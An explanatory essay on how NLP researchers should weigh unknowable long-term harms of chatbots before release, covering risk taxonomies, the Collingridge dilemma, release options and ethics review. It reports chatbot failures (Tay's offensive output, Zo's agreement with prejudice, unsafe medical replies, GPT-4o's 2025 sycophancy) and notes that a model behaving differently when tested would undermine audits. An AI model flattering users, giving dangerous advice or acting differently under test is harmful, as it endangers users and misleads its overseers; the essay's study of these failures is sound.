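# Research on language systems whose long-term harms cannot be known: what researchers owe and how they should decide

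## What does it mean for a language system's long-term risks to be unknown?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse or produce human language, such as spelling checkers, translation programs, search engines and chatbots. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict language and so can produce it. Researchers at universities and companies build these models and describe them in papers. Often they also publish the model itself or put it on a website where anyone can talk to it.

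Downstream harm is harm that arises after publication, through the use, misuse or wide adoption of a system. Some of it happens within hours, as when a chatbot insults somebody, but other harms may take years to develop, such as a change in how people make friends or in what they believe about one another. Researchers have to decide whether to publish before the slower harms could have appeared, often without knowing what to look for.

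### From old texts to live conversation

For most of the field's history, NLP researchers had little reason to worry about unknown long-term risks. *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) attributes this to the texts researchers used. They worked on newswire, which has no strong link to any particular author, and on novels, which had often been in print for a long time. A program that labels the verbs in an old newspaper article is unlikely to harm the journalist who wrote it.

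Research ethics developed around experiments on people. After the Nuremberg trials exposed the experiments of Nazi doctors, medicine adopted rules for such experiments, and research institutions now have a committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) that approves or rejects them before they start. These boards protect "human subjects". In 1981, US regulators defined a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. They kept that wording in 1991, as the National Academies Press' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* records. A linguist who studies a disk of newspaper articles doesn't intervene in anyone's life or obtain private information, so under this definition the work has no human subjects.

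The field's literature reflected that. When Hovy and Spruit searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics for words beginning with "ethic", they found three items: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper mostly about the legal status and quality of data sets. A keyword search can miss papers that discuss harm without using the word "ethics", but three is still very few for a whole discipline.

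By then researchers had moved on to social media posts, whose authors are alive and can be affected by the results. People's writing also reveals more than they intend, and NLP researchers had built tools that guess a writer's age, gender or background from text alone. Hovy and Spruit also worried about how other people would use the field's tools. Methods that establish who wrote a historical text can identify an anonymous political dissident, and methods that detect fake reviews can generate them. Hovy and Spruit discuss such cases as dual use, which strictly means deliberately harmful reuse of work made without harmful intent. Like some other authors, they also use the term for unintended consequences.

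Chatbot research was a partial exception to all this, because people do talk to the system during the experiment, so a review board may well examine it. But under the federal human-subjects rule in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This restriction makes some sense, because a board that could veto every future use of knowledge would be close to a censor. Still, it means that a board reviewing a chatbot can consider whether it will upset the forty volunteers who test it, but not what it might do to several million people over ten years.

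That second question became pressing once researchers could train a chatbot on huge quantities of online conversation and have it chat about anything. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) addresses it for these models. (E2E, or "end-to-end", means that the model learns to go straight from a user's message to a reply, with no hand-built steps in between.) Hovy and Spruit were among the seven authors, and three of the others worked at Facebook, which built such models. Dinan and colleagues point out that a chatbot interacts with users in a way that earlier language tools did not. Users treat it as a partner in conversation, and a person in a crisis may ask it for help. They add that the consequences of the research may take years or even decades to surface.

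### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech a "risk" is any possible harm. Specialists use the word more narrowly, and the narrow sense matters here because much of the machinery for managing risk works only there. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws together case studies of asbestos, BSE and other hazards, separates three conditions:

- **Risk:** all the possible outcomes are known in advance, and probabilities can adequately express how likely each one is.
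- **Uncertainty:** the outcomes are known, but there is no adequate basis, in evidence or in theory, for giving them probabilities.
- **Ignorance:** some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown.

In *Humankind and the Environment*, Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992) illustrate the same conditions with horse racing. A racegoer who has studied the form gives each horse a probability of winning, which is risk. The racegoer also knows that bad weather sometimes stops the racing but has never estimated how likely that is, which is uncertainty. After a few months away, the racegoer returns to find that the course has become a shopping mall. This is ignorance, because the racegoer had never considered that it could happen.

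The two accounts differ on what makes a situation one of risk. For Faber and colleagues, a personal estimate of the probability is enough, while the European Environment Agency requires an adequate basis for the number. This difference will matter for decisions. Anyone can produce a probability that a chatbot will make its users lonelier, but whether a decision should take that number into account is seriously disputed, and the answer depends on which definition one accepts.

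Deep uncertainty is the general term for everything beyond risk in the strict sense. It means that the probabilities, the outcomes or the way to value them are unknown or disputed. Ignorance is the kind of deep uncertainty in which nobody has thought of some of the outcomes.

Of a chatbot's possible harms, offensive replies come closest to plain risk. Dinan and colleagues gave several models 180 messages in each of four settings and ran automatic detectors over the replies. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, 5 of the 180 replies to pleasant small talk were flagged by at least one detector, compared with 51 of 180 when the messages were themselves abusive or unsafe. So a team that knows roughly what its users will type can estimate how often the system will offend them. The estimate would be very rough, because the detectors miss a lot. On a separate set of 500 utterances,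 the most sensitive of the three caught only about half of the unsafe ones, and a list of rude words caught 7%. The models are long obsolete, but estimates of even the most countable harm still depend on a guess about the users and on a fallible measuring tool.

Dependence on a companion chatbot is a case of uncertainty. Dinan and colleagues describe the worry that a system that is always available might displace human company, and that its users might become less motivated to deal with people and less tolerant of other people's limited patience. Although this outcome is easy to describe, a team about to release a new system in 2021 had no basis for saying whether it would happen to one user in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and could not have found out by sending the system test messages, however many they sent.

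Examples of ignorance have to come from the past, because a harm is no longer unthought-of once somebody writes it down. A small example is Alana, a 2017 chatbot that read out news. One of its items, from the *Washington Post*, contained the sentence "Santa Claus is definitely dead." Probably nobody who connected a chatbot to a respectable newspaper had listed this as a possible harm to children. A much larger example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were inert and less hazardous in the usual ways than the refrigerants they replaced. According to the European Environment Agency, the possibility of an ozone hole had escaped notice until scientists proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion in 1974. Before then, nobody had assigned it any probability, even a low one.

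### What nobody has studied and what nobody could

A language system's long-term risks can be unknown in two ways. The answer may already exist, or a study could produce it now, which Faber and colleagues call reducible ignorance. They call the ignorance irreducible when the answer depends on things that have not happened yet and so cannot be known in advance.

Researchers can reduce some of their ignorance by asking people who already know the answer, as Alana's makers could have asked any parent about Santa Claus. Other gaps need research, which may not happen. British officials identified BSE, the cattle disease, in 1986. The government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but work to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. In the meantime, according to the European Environment Agency's account, officials kept citing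 a lack of evidence when nobody was looking for any. Similar questions about chatbots include whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect and whether it agrees more readily with a user who sounds certain. A small team could find out in a few weeks, and if it publishes without doing so, it is responsible for that gap in its knowledge.

No study can settle before release whether people who grow up with a chatbot at home will confide less in their friends, because no one has grown up with one yet. A longer study would not fully solve the problem, because people adapt to what is around them and the release itself changes the conditions under which they adapt. Faber and colleagues illustrate the general point with a farmer whose way of ploughing a hillside changes what can later grow there. Forecasts of social effects have the same problem, with the added complication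 that people can read the forecast and change their behaviour in response.

Later inventions are a second reason long-term risks can be unknown. A model's effects in five years depend on what others have connected it to by then, and nobody can fully describe a future invention without inventing it. Changing values are a third reason. van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, in *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023), observe that sustainability was not always a relevant value in designing energy technology. An earlier engineer could have predicted a power station's emissions exactly and still not have foreseen that people would come to object to them.

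(The full catalogue of irreducible ignorance in Faber and colleagues also takes in chaotic systems, the ambiguity of ordinary language and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The first may well apply to societies. The last does very little work for anyone deciding whether to release a chatbot.)

However, as their paper notes, we can tell the two kinds of ignorance apart only in hindsight. If research closes a gap in knowledge, the gap was reducible, but while it stays open, nobody can be sure. They therefore call the belief that more study will eventually settle a matter an act of faith. The opposite claim deserves the same suspicion, because a team that declares its system's long-term effects unknowable may be right, or it may not have wanted to run the studies that could reveal them.

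We can know something about a risk without knowing what the harm will be. Nobody foresaw the ozone hole, but chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new, would persist and would spread everywhere. So if a problem arose, both the chemicals and the problem would take many years to go away. The European Environment Agency treats novelty, persistence and spread as warning signs that regulators could have recognized without knowing what the harm would be. It makes sense to ask about the same properties in a language model. Its makers may know whether they could recall it after release even if they can't predict what it will do.

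### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of the problem of timing in a 1980 book. He argued that while a technology is young, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

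A laboratory team with a six-week-old conversational model on its own machines could retrain, restrict or delete it in an afternoon, but would have little evidence for deciding whether to do so. If only a dozen colleagues have talked to the model, there are no data on whether it makes lonely people lonelier, because no lonely person has yet used it for a year.

Suppose that five years later a careful study finds that the companion chatbot does harm its lonely users. By then companies have built products on the model and schools have written it into lessons. The lonely users are also the people who would suffer most if it were switched off. The two halves of the dilemma are unusually closely linked for a companion chatbot, because people's dependence on it is both the evidence of harm and the main obstacle to withdrawing it.

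The dilemma describes a tendency, not a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says that the social conditions that support knowledge are "often" in tension with those that support control. How badly they conflict depends partly on how makers introduce the technology. For example, makers can learn something from a trial with a few hundred users while the technology is still easy to control.

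This was close to Collingridge's own view. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. Rather than rely on better prediction, he wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, choose technologies that still perform tolerably after a mistake, and prefer decisions they could later correct. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may be about a class of similar decisions, and that it can exist before anyone understands the technology at hand. A team with a new chatbot knows little about how it will affect society, but may know a good deal about what happens with products that nobody can withdraw.

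### Three uncertainties about a conversational model

Dinan and colleagues sort what a research team does not know under three heads. (They use "uncertainty" loosely, for ignorance as well.)

One kind of uncertainty is about behaviour and misuse. The system may produce offensive content, go along with a user who does, or give dangerous advice in an emergency, and small changes in the input can change the result. The researchers gave models the same insult to a social group in three nearly identical wordings. For the smaller BlenderBot model, an automatic tone classifier put all three replies in the same class only 29% of the time. More testing can reduce this uncertainty, though the researchers acknowledge that their tests can reveal particular errors but never prove that there are no others. Misuse is harder to test for because it depends on what strangers think of doing. The number of users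 also depends on them, and may be far higher or lower than the system's makers planned for.

Another uncertainty is how the models will affect society, including long-term consequences both good and bad. These effects can arise even when a system behaves exactly as its designers intended. For example, a chatbot that comforts people well and never says anything offensive could still change what people expect from one another. Laboratory tests of the chatbot's replies reveal little about this change because it occurs in people's expectations.

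The last uncertainty is about values. Dinan and colleagues imagine a companion that always tells people what they most want to hear, even where this feeds an addictive pattern. People disagree today about whether the law should treat it like a drug or adults should be the sole judges of how they use it, and the balance of opinion may shift. Dinan and colleagues draw here on van de Poel (2018), who notes in *Design for value change* that the literature on designing technology around human values had given little attention to values that change while the technology is in use. Social media is a recent case. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023), fake news and political polarisation made "truth" and "harm prevention" into new values that now guide which messages platforms allow. Even a perfect forecast of events would leave this uncertainty, because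 it would not include how the people who live through those events will judge them.

Dinan and colleagues therefore define safety as resilience rather than the absence of risk. By resilience they mean the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. This is a sensible response to ignorance, but it assumes that someone can still adapt the system after release, which depends on the form of the release.

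### One model, two releases

Dinan and colleagues illustrate the choice with an imaginary team that makes two decisions. The team has trained a conversational model with several billion parameters, mostly on English-language conversations from the internet, and has published a peer-reviewed paper about it.

In the first case, the team wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other academics can reproduce the work and build on it. Anyone can run and alter a model released this way, which is called an open-weights model. In the second case, the same team also wants to offer a small public demo of the model, in a chat window on a website, so that people without technical training can see what it can and cannot do.

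Before it publishes the weights, the team can attach a restrictive licence, release a less powerful version first, or give the weights only to researchers who apply and explain their plans, though someone has to read the applications. After publication, the team has very few options. It will have trouble even estimating how many people have the model. It can open a page for reports of problems and publish an improved version, but that does not replace the copies other people already have. A licence gives the team grounds for complaint against a person who breaks it, but does not bring back the copy. In Collingridge's terms, a team that publishes open weights loses control on the first day, before anyone has had time to learn about the long-term effects.

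The demo gives the team far more control. The team can set a minimum age, require a password, and limit the number of users. If a new harm comes to light, it can block an abusive user, correct the model for everyone at once, or take the demo down. But it cannot undo a conversation that has already happened, and a correction may come too late to prevent harm. In an exchange from a study by Bickmore and colleagues (2018), reprinted by Dinan and colleagues, a participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about taking OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concluded that it was fine to drink until ten, and the researchers classed the potential harm as death.

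The demo is reversible, but researchers can learn only a limited amount from it. A few hundred visitors over a month will turn up plenty of bad replies but almost nothing about what the model would do to a society that used it daily. Withholding the model altogether has drawbacks too. In 2020, Google cited safety when it did not offer its chatbot Meena as a public demo. It did not publish the model either, which made it hard for anyone outside to reproduce the experiments. But a team can later reverse a decision to withhold a model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

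The team has a finished model, a paper and two proposals. It needs to work out how much of the harm it could foresee if it tried, and who will have to answer for the harm that nobody foresaw. It also needs a defensible way to decide without certainty, which will never come.

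## How can researchers look for harms before they publish?

Dinan and colleagues give their imaginary team a procedure with eight steps: state the intended use, consider the audience, envision the impact, investigate it, seek wider viewpoints, set policies, be transparent, and turn feedback into improvements. The researchers want the procedure to direct a team's effort towards the harms the team can reduce, and to block beneficial work only in extreme circumstances. It doesn't give a model a pass or fail result. The demo is the better of the team's two proposals to take through the steps, because the team can still change a demo after learning from it.

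### Eight steps for a chat demo

The team begins by writing down what the demo is for. It may want to collect conversations for research, with the visitors' consent, or only to show the public what such models can and can't do. Dinan and colleagues also suggest asking whether that purpose requires releasing the model in this form. A team that only wants to show the public how the model fails might be able to publish a page of sample conversations instead. Writing down the intended use also makes it easier to think of other uses, such as a visitor treating the demo as a therapist, but the team still won't know how many visitors will do that.

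The next step is to consider the audience. The model learned mostly from English, so most visitors will probably speak English, but they won't all agree on what is polite. Adding "please" makes a request polite in English, but people from Arabic-speaking cultures may find it awkward or even rude among close friends. Visitors will also know less than NLP researchers about how these systems fail. The team can limit how many people it lets in, but it has no good way to tell which of them are lonely or are minors claiming to be adults.

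Envisioning the impact means listing possible benefits and harms. The team can read about what happened to similar systems and ask whether its own differs in ways that matter. One known failure is going along with a user's prejudice, as when a user told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work and it answered "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues also suggest asking how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. This question can suggest harms that haven't happened yet, which reading about past systems can't do. But the answers still come from the team's own imagination, and the exercise doesn't show which of them are likely.

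The team then tries to measure the harms it has imagined. It can run automatic detectors over the model's replies, have people judge them, or let a small group that resembles the intended audience use the demo for a while. These tests supply most of the numbers in the procedure, which are easy to misread.

Researchers can get wider viewpoints from people outside the team, such as specialists in a relevant subject or members of communities that the demo might affect. Dinan and colleagues cite surveys in which white men rated the same behaviours as less risky than women and non-white men did, so a team's make-up may affect which harms it takes seriously. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a more demanding form of outside help, in which people from stereotyped groups tried to get language models to produce stereotypes about their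 own group. Some found it surprisingly easy. One participant said afterwards, "I'd never really thought of stereotypes in AI as such a dangerous factor". But the participants also had to read the results, which made an abstract threat personal. Such testers give a team information it couldn't have produced itself, but the work puts some strain on them.

People outside the research team can also be harmed by worrying about a risk, even if they are wrong about it. Dinan and colleagues imagine a parent who falls ill from worrying that a companion chatbot is making their child incapable of friendship. The illness is a harm even if later data show no such effect, and the team could have learned about the fear by asking parents.

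The age limit, the password and the cap on visitors are policies that limit how many people encounter harms the team has missed, but they don't reveal those harms. For transparency, the team can write a model card for other researchers, setting out the model's intended uses and test results. Visitors to the demo need a much shorter notice stating who is responsible, what the demo is for, what can go wrong, how to complain, and that they are talking to a machine. This notice can only warn of harms the team already knows about. Visitors might not read a very thorough list of warnings, and research on privacy notices found that those of intermediate length informed people best.

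Finally, the team gives visitors an easy way to report problems and plans how to act on the reports. This step is the most likely to reveal problems nobody on the team had thought of, but it only works after release. It also depends on visitors noticing the harm, so they are more likely to report an insult from the chatbot than a gradual change, such as coming to prefer the chatbot to their friends.

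### What the tests miss

Laboratory conversations can differ greatly from real ones. When Dinan and colleagues tested the smaller version of BlenderBot on pleasant small talk written by paid workers, detectors flagged 2 of its 180 replies. With the same number of messages from Twitter, they flagged 30. The researchers chose the tweets because they were closer to what people write when they aren't paid to be pleasant, not because they were abusive. Testing only on the small talk would have greatly underestimated the problem, though even tweets are only a rough guide to what visitors would type into a chat window.

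A team that looks only at totals could also easily mistake a fall in flagged replies for an improvement in safety. DialoGPT, another model in the same tests, produced 80 flagged replies to 180 openly unsafe messages, but only 35 when the messages came from conversations in which people were trying to trick a chatbot into unsafe language. The researchers suggest that the trick messages contained subtler offence, which either the model or the detectors may have failed to recognize.

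Researchers can also only write tests for dangers they have thought of. A detector trained on insults won't flag a polite reply that encourages a user to stop taking their medication. Dinan and colleagues describe their automatic tests as a preliminary check and warn that developers could game them. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until the detectors stop flagging its replies, the model may be safer, or it may only have learned to avoid the words they detect.

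Slow effects are even harder to detect. The team could extend its trial from a month to two years, but by then it would probably have replaced the model. The trial would also include only a few hundred volunteers, whose friends mostly don't use the chatbot. If the harm arises only once most of a person's friends also confide in chatbots, a trial of that size can't produce it, however long it lasts.

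Audits before release may also become less informative as models become more capable. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An audit is informative only if a model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere. If a model could tell tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence that it would behave well with the public.

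### How conferences made foresight a duty

Nobody has to follow the eight steps. The formal duty to think about consequences has come mainly from conferences, where most machine learning and NLP researchers publish their work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require a statement of "broader impact" in every paper, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers gave mixed signals about whether the statement could affect acceptance. One official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could write just that, using a sentence the organisers supplied.

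The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the conference's new chairs, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance and more freedom about where to discuss these matters. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harms. The discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

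NeurIPS also has an ethics review, but only for papers that somebody raises a concern about during the technical review. In 2021 the ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, though the chairs reserved the right to do so in extreme cases. NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate section on impact. Under the code, authors should disclose the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research and consider a list of concerns that includes safety, surveillance, discrimination and deception. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. The conference can revoke a paper's publication for a violation, even after acceptance, but this penalty would be hard to apply to a team that did not foresee any harms because it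 did not look for them.

In NLP, members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) must follow its code of ethics. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the association's conferences, has authors complete a responsible research checklist based largely on the NeurIPS one. One of its questions is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The guidance suggests considering disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, privacy, unfairness to disadvantaged groups and the environmental cost of training. Under the guidance, approval from an ethics board doesn't remove the need to discuss effects on society, so the checklist covers effects that the human-subjects rules leave out. None of the guidance's examples concerns what years of conversation might do to a user.

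Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify it. If they systematically leave out both the relevant sections and the justifications, the organisers reject the paper without review. For a long time, only reviewers saw the answers. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL conferences now publish them with each accepted paper, starting with EMNLP, one of the largest. The organisers hope authors will think more carefully if colleagues can read their answers.

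### What researchers wrote when they had to

The 2020 statements are the best record of what happens when a whole field has to write about consequences at once. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 of them. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers had statements that in effect opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 2% for applied ones. NLP papers had much longer statements than average, even excluding the longest, a 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

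Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the contents of 300 randomly drawn statements into themes. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in only 6%. Some authors wrote almost entirely about benefits and added a brief caveat at the end. One group noted that its method, like any of its kind, could have military applications.

Of the 300 statements, 193 mentioned who might be affected, but only 31 mentioned when, and those rarely did more than separate immediate effects from later ones. The other authors may have thought about the long term without writing about it, since the instructions didn't ask for a timescale and people don't write down everything they think. They had also heard about the requirement when many of the projects were nearly finished. Still, a reader would have learned very little from the statements about what this research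 might do over ten years.

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) looked at how researchers consider unintended consequences when they aren't filling in a form. The study interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, from doctoral students to full professors, all working on systems that the public might one day use. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had experienced some in their own work. None tried to anticipate them as a regular part of their research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

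Interviewees gave several reasons for not looking for harms. Some relied on their institution's review board, although under US rules those boards should not consider long-range effects. Others thought good intentions made harm unlikely. One professor whose work aimed to reduce an existing problem said it didn't make sense to worry about the research's negative consequences. Doctoral students often assumed their supervisors would spot trouble, while some new faculty members said they felt unequipped to do so. Twenty interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Surveys of NLP researchers are a better guide to that, but the interviews help explain why people who sincerely care about consequences may not look for them.

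One interviewee, a doctoral student in NLP, had been in almost the same position as the team with the demo. The student's group put a prototype online with a paper. "[W]e didn't expect a lot of people would just play with a demo", the student said, because research prototypes usually attract few visitors. This one received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The student spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually published a disclaimer. The group could have prepared for this without predicting any particular harm, by asking what it would do if a thousand times more people came than it expected.

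### Reviewing a project before it has money

By the time researchers write a conference paper, they have usually collected the data and built the system. Stanford University tried reviewing research earlier. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they set up with a programme that funds AI research at the university. Researchers whose proposals the programme wants to fund must complete the review before they receive the money.

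Applicants write a page or more about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their research design applies them. The organisers added the second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one of them from outside its field. The panel's members came from departments including philosophy, medicine and computer science. The panel can approve the proposal, send comments that the applicants must answer, or in rare cases recommend against funding.

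One proposal was for an AI tutor meant to keep students from dropping out. The panel noticed that the tutor might concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The panel also asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, test it with diverse groups, and work with experts in educational equity. Because these commitments concern the design, making them after the system was finished would not have been useful.

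In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six of them large. It required answers from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised at least one issue that the researchers had not. This is good evidence that teams overlook issues an informed outsider can find by reading a few pages. We don't know how many of these issues would have led to harm.

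Evidence that the review changed the research is weaker. Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. In later interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, although one of them had decided to make privacy the main research question. Six expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun, and five reported no effect. The remaining researcher said it might have made a difference, but the panel's comments concerned data already collected. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review. Some people had applied to the programme because of the review, so they probably cared about ethics already.

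The researchers mainly complained that they wanted more help. One in medicine said that the panel raised issues but didn't help to judge how serious they were or whether the benefits outweighed them. Making those judgments is the hardest part when a chatbot's long-term effects are unknown, and a panel of professors has no special way of knowing the answer.

### Asking a language model for ideas

A small team may not have a panel to consult, so in the past few years researchers have tried using language models to suggest harms instead. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) ("RAI" is short for "responsible AI") lists many ordinary templates and checklists, including a tool for imagining the long-term effects of interactive systems. But a blank template is of limited use to people who don't know what to put in it.

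In *Privy* (2025), practitioners assessed the privacy risks of product ideas with either a structured template or a version that added a language model's suggestions. Privacy experts rated the assessments made with the model's help significantly higher, both for identifying risks and for reducing them. Participants often used the suggestions to find risks they had overlooked.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports more mixed results for teams. The AI's help made participants less anxious and sometimes improved the quality of their lists, but they wanted it to support their judgement rather than replace it. For a companion chatbot, one of the systems in the study, the AI suggested fraud, indoctrination, radicalisation and exploitation as possible harms. A team with a demo would benefit from considering all of these, but people had already written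 about them many times.

The main limit of such tools is probably that they are less useful for finding harms that nobody has described yet. They work well for things a team could learn by asking somebody who knows, because a language model is trained on what many such people wrote. Experts who rate a tool's list won't notice this weakness, since they can only compare the list with the dangers they know about.

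The tools also make mistakes. NeurIPS let authors try a language model that checked their answers to the conference checklist. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), 20 of 52 authors who gave feedback complained that it was inaccurate, and 14 that it was too strict, though some did improve their papers. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes an AI adviser on research ethics, warns that people, especially students, may rely on its recommendations instead of reflecting for themselves. A team could now have one language model write its impact statement and another check it, without anyone on the team thinking about impact.

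### Do the statements become a formality?

Critics of these requirements say that people will always find the easiest way to satisfy them. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues made this complaint about research ethics in general in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019), saying that approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funding bodies tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to bring up harm. Several researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues described impact statements as superficial. One student observed that people think about consequences when they write up a study rather than when they design it.

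Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this charge so far in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied ICLR, another large machine learning conference, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions for ethics review. The team found 446 later versions of flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared each with the original to see what the authors had done about the concern.

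| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the research itself. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version.

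These numbers probably make ethics review look somewhat worse than it is. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. They searched for later versions by comparing titles, authors and abstracts, which makes a thoroughly reworked project harder to find. The study also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have changed something to get in. Even so, these omissions seem very unlikely to turn 17% into a majority.

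Defenders can reply that impact statements are meant to train researchers to notice harms, which takes more than one paper. Some evidence supports this. NeurIPS said theoretical papers could skip the statement in 2020, but 75% of them included one anyway. An engineer at Stanford said the prospect of embarrassment in front of the review panel led the team to spend two hours thinking of "bad ways of using this technology", though nobody had told them to spend that long.

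On this evidence, the critics are mostly right about statements written after the work is finished, but the defenders have a better case when researchers write early and must answer to someone who can delay their funding. Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% can't settle the matter, because researchers reported the first figure about themselves, while the second reflects what outsiders could see in the papers. Still, the difference in timing could plausibly explain a real difference in effect. Nishi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and recommend an ethics review before the full paper and a rule that authors must confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Dawson and colleagues would add a review after the research is over, when there is more to learn from.

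Researchers also tend to look for familiar harms. Those who expect a question about bias will look for bias, which is useful, but a field can become very good at finding the harms on its list while missing one that develops more slowly. The fact that researchers made predictions about chatbots doesn't show that those predictions came true.

The team with the demo has already trained its model, so a review can no longer change the data or the design. The team can still decide who may use the model and on what terms. In an afternoon, two critical outsiders would probably find something the team has missed, and the team could still act on it.

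## Which harms of chatbots were foreseen, and which came as a surprise?

Two long papers from 2021 record what researchers expected of chatbots before hundreds of millions of people used them. Dinan and colleagues wrote about conversational models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), covered language models in general. Most of Weidinger's group worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they finished the paper in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

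Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". The observed risks included stereotypes, toxic language, false information and bad medical or legal advice. The anticipated risks included cheaper disinformation, more convincing scams, help with writing malicious code, and people relying too much on a chatbot because it seemed human. The researchers left out anything that depended on capabilities several years away. They also expected to have missed some risks that would become visible only with time.

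"Observed" usually meant that somebody had seen a model produce harmful text, which doesn't show that the text harmed anyone. As evidence of dangerous medical advice, Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It answered, "I think you should". The chatbot had a real fault, but the claim that a real patient would someday get such an answer and act on it was still a prediction.

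Dinan and colleagues named three ways a chatbot's replies can do harm. In the "instigator effect", the chatbot produces offensive content itself, as Microsoft's Tay did in March 2016 before the company shut it down. In the "yea-sayer effect", it goes along with something harmful the user has said, as Zo did. In the "impostor effect", it gives unsafe advice in a serious situation, as Siri did to the participant who had taken OxyContin. They also saw that the yea-sayer effect could be dangerous in a crisis, because a chatbot might agree with a user who talked about self-harm. People seemed unusually willing to tell chatbots about their mental health, yet Dinan and colleagues knew of little research on this danger in conversational AI. They raised the worry about companions displacing human company in a separate discussion of conflicting values.

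### An update that agreed too much

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

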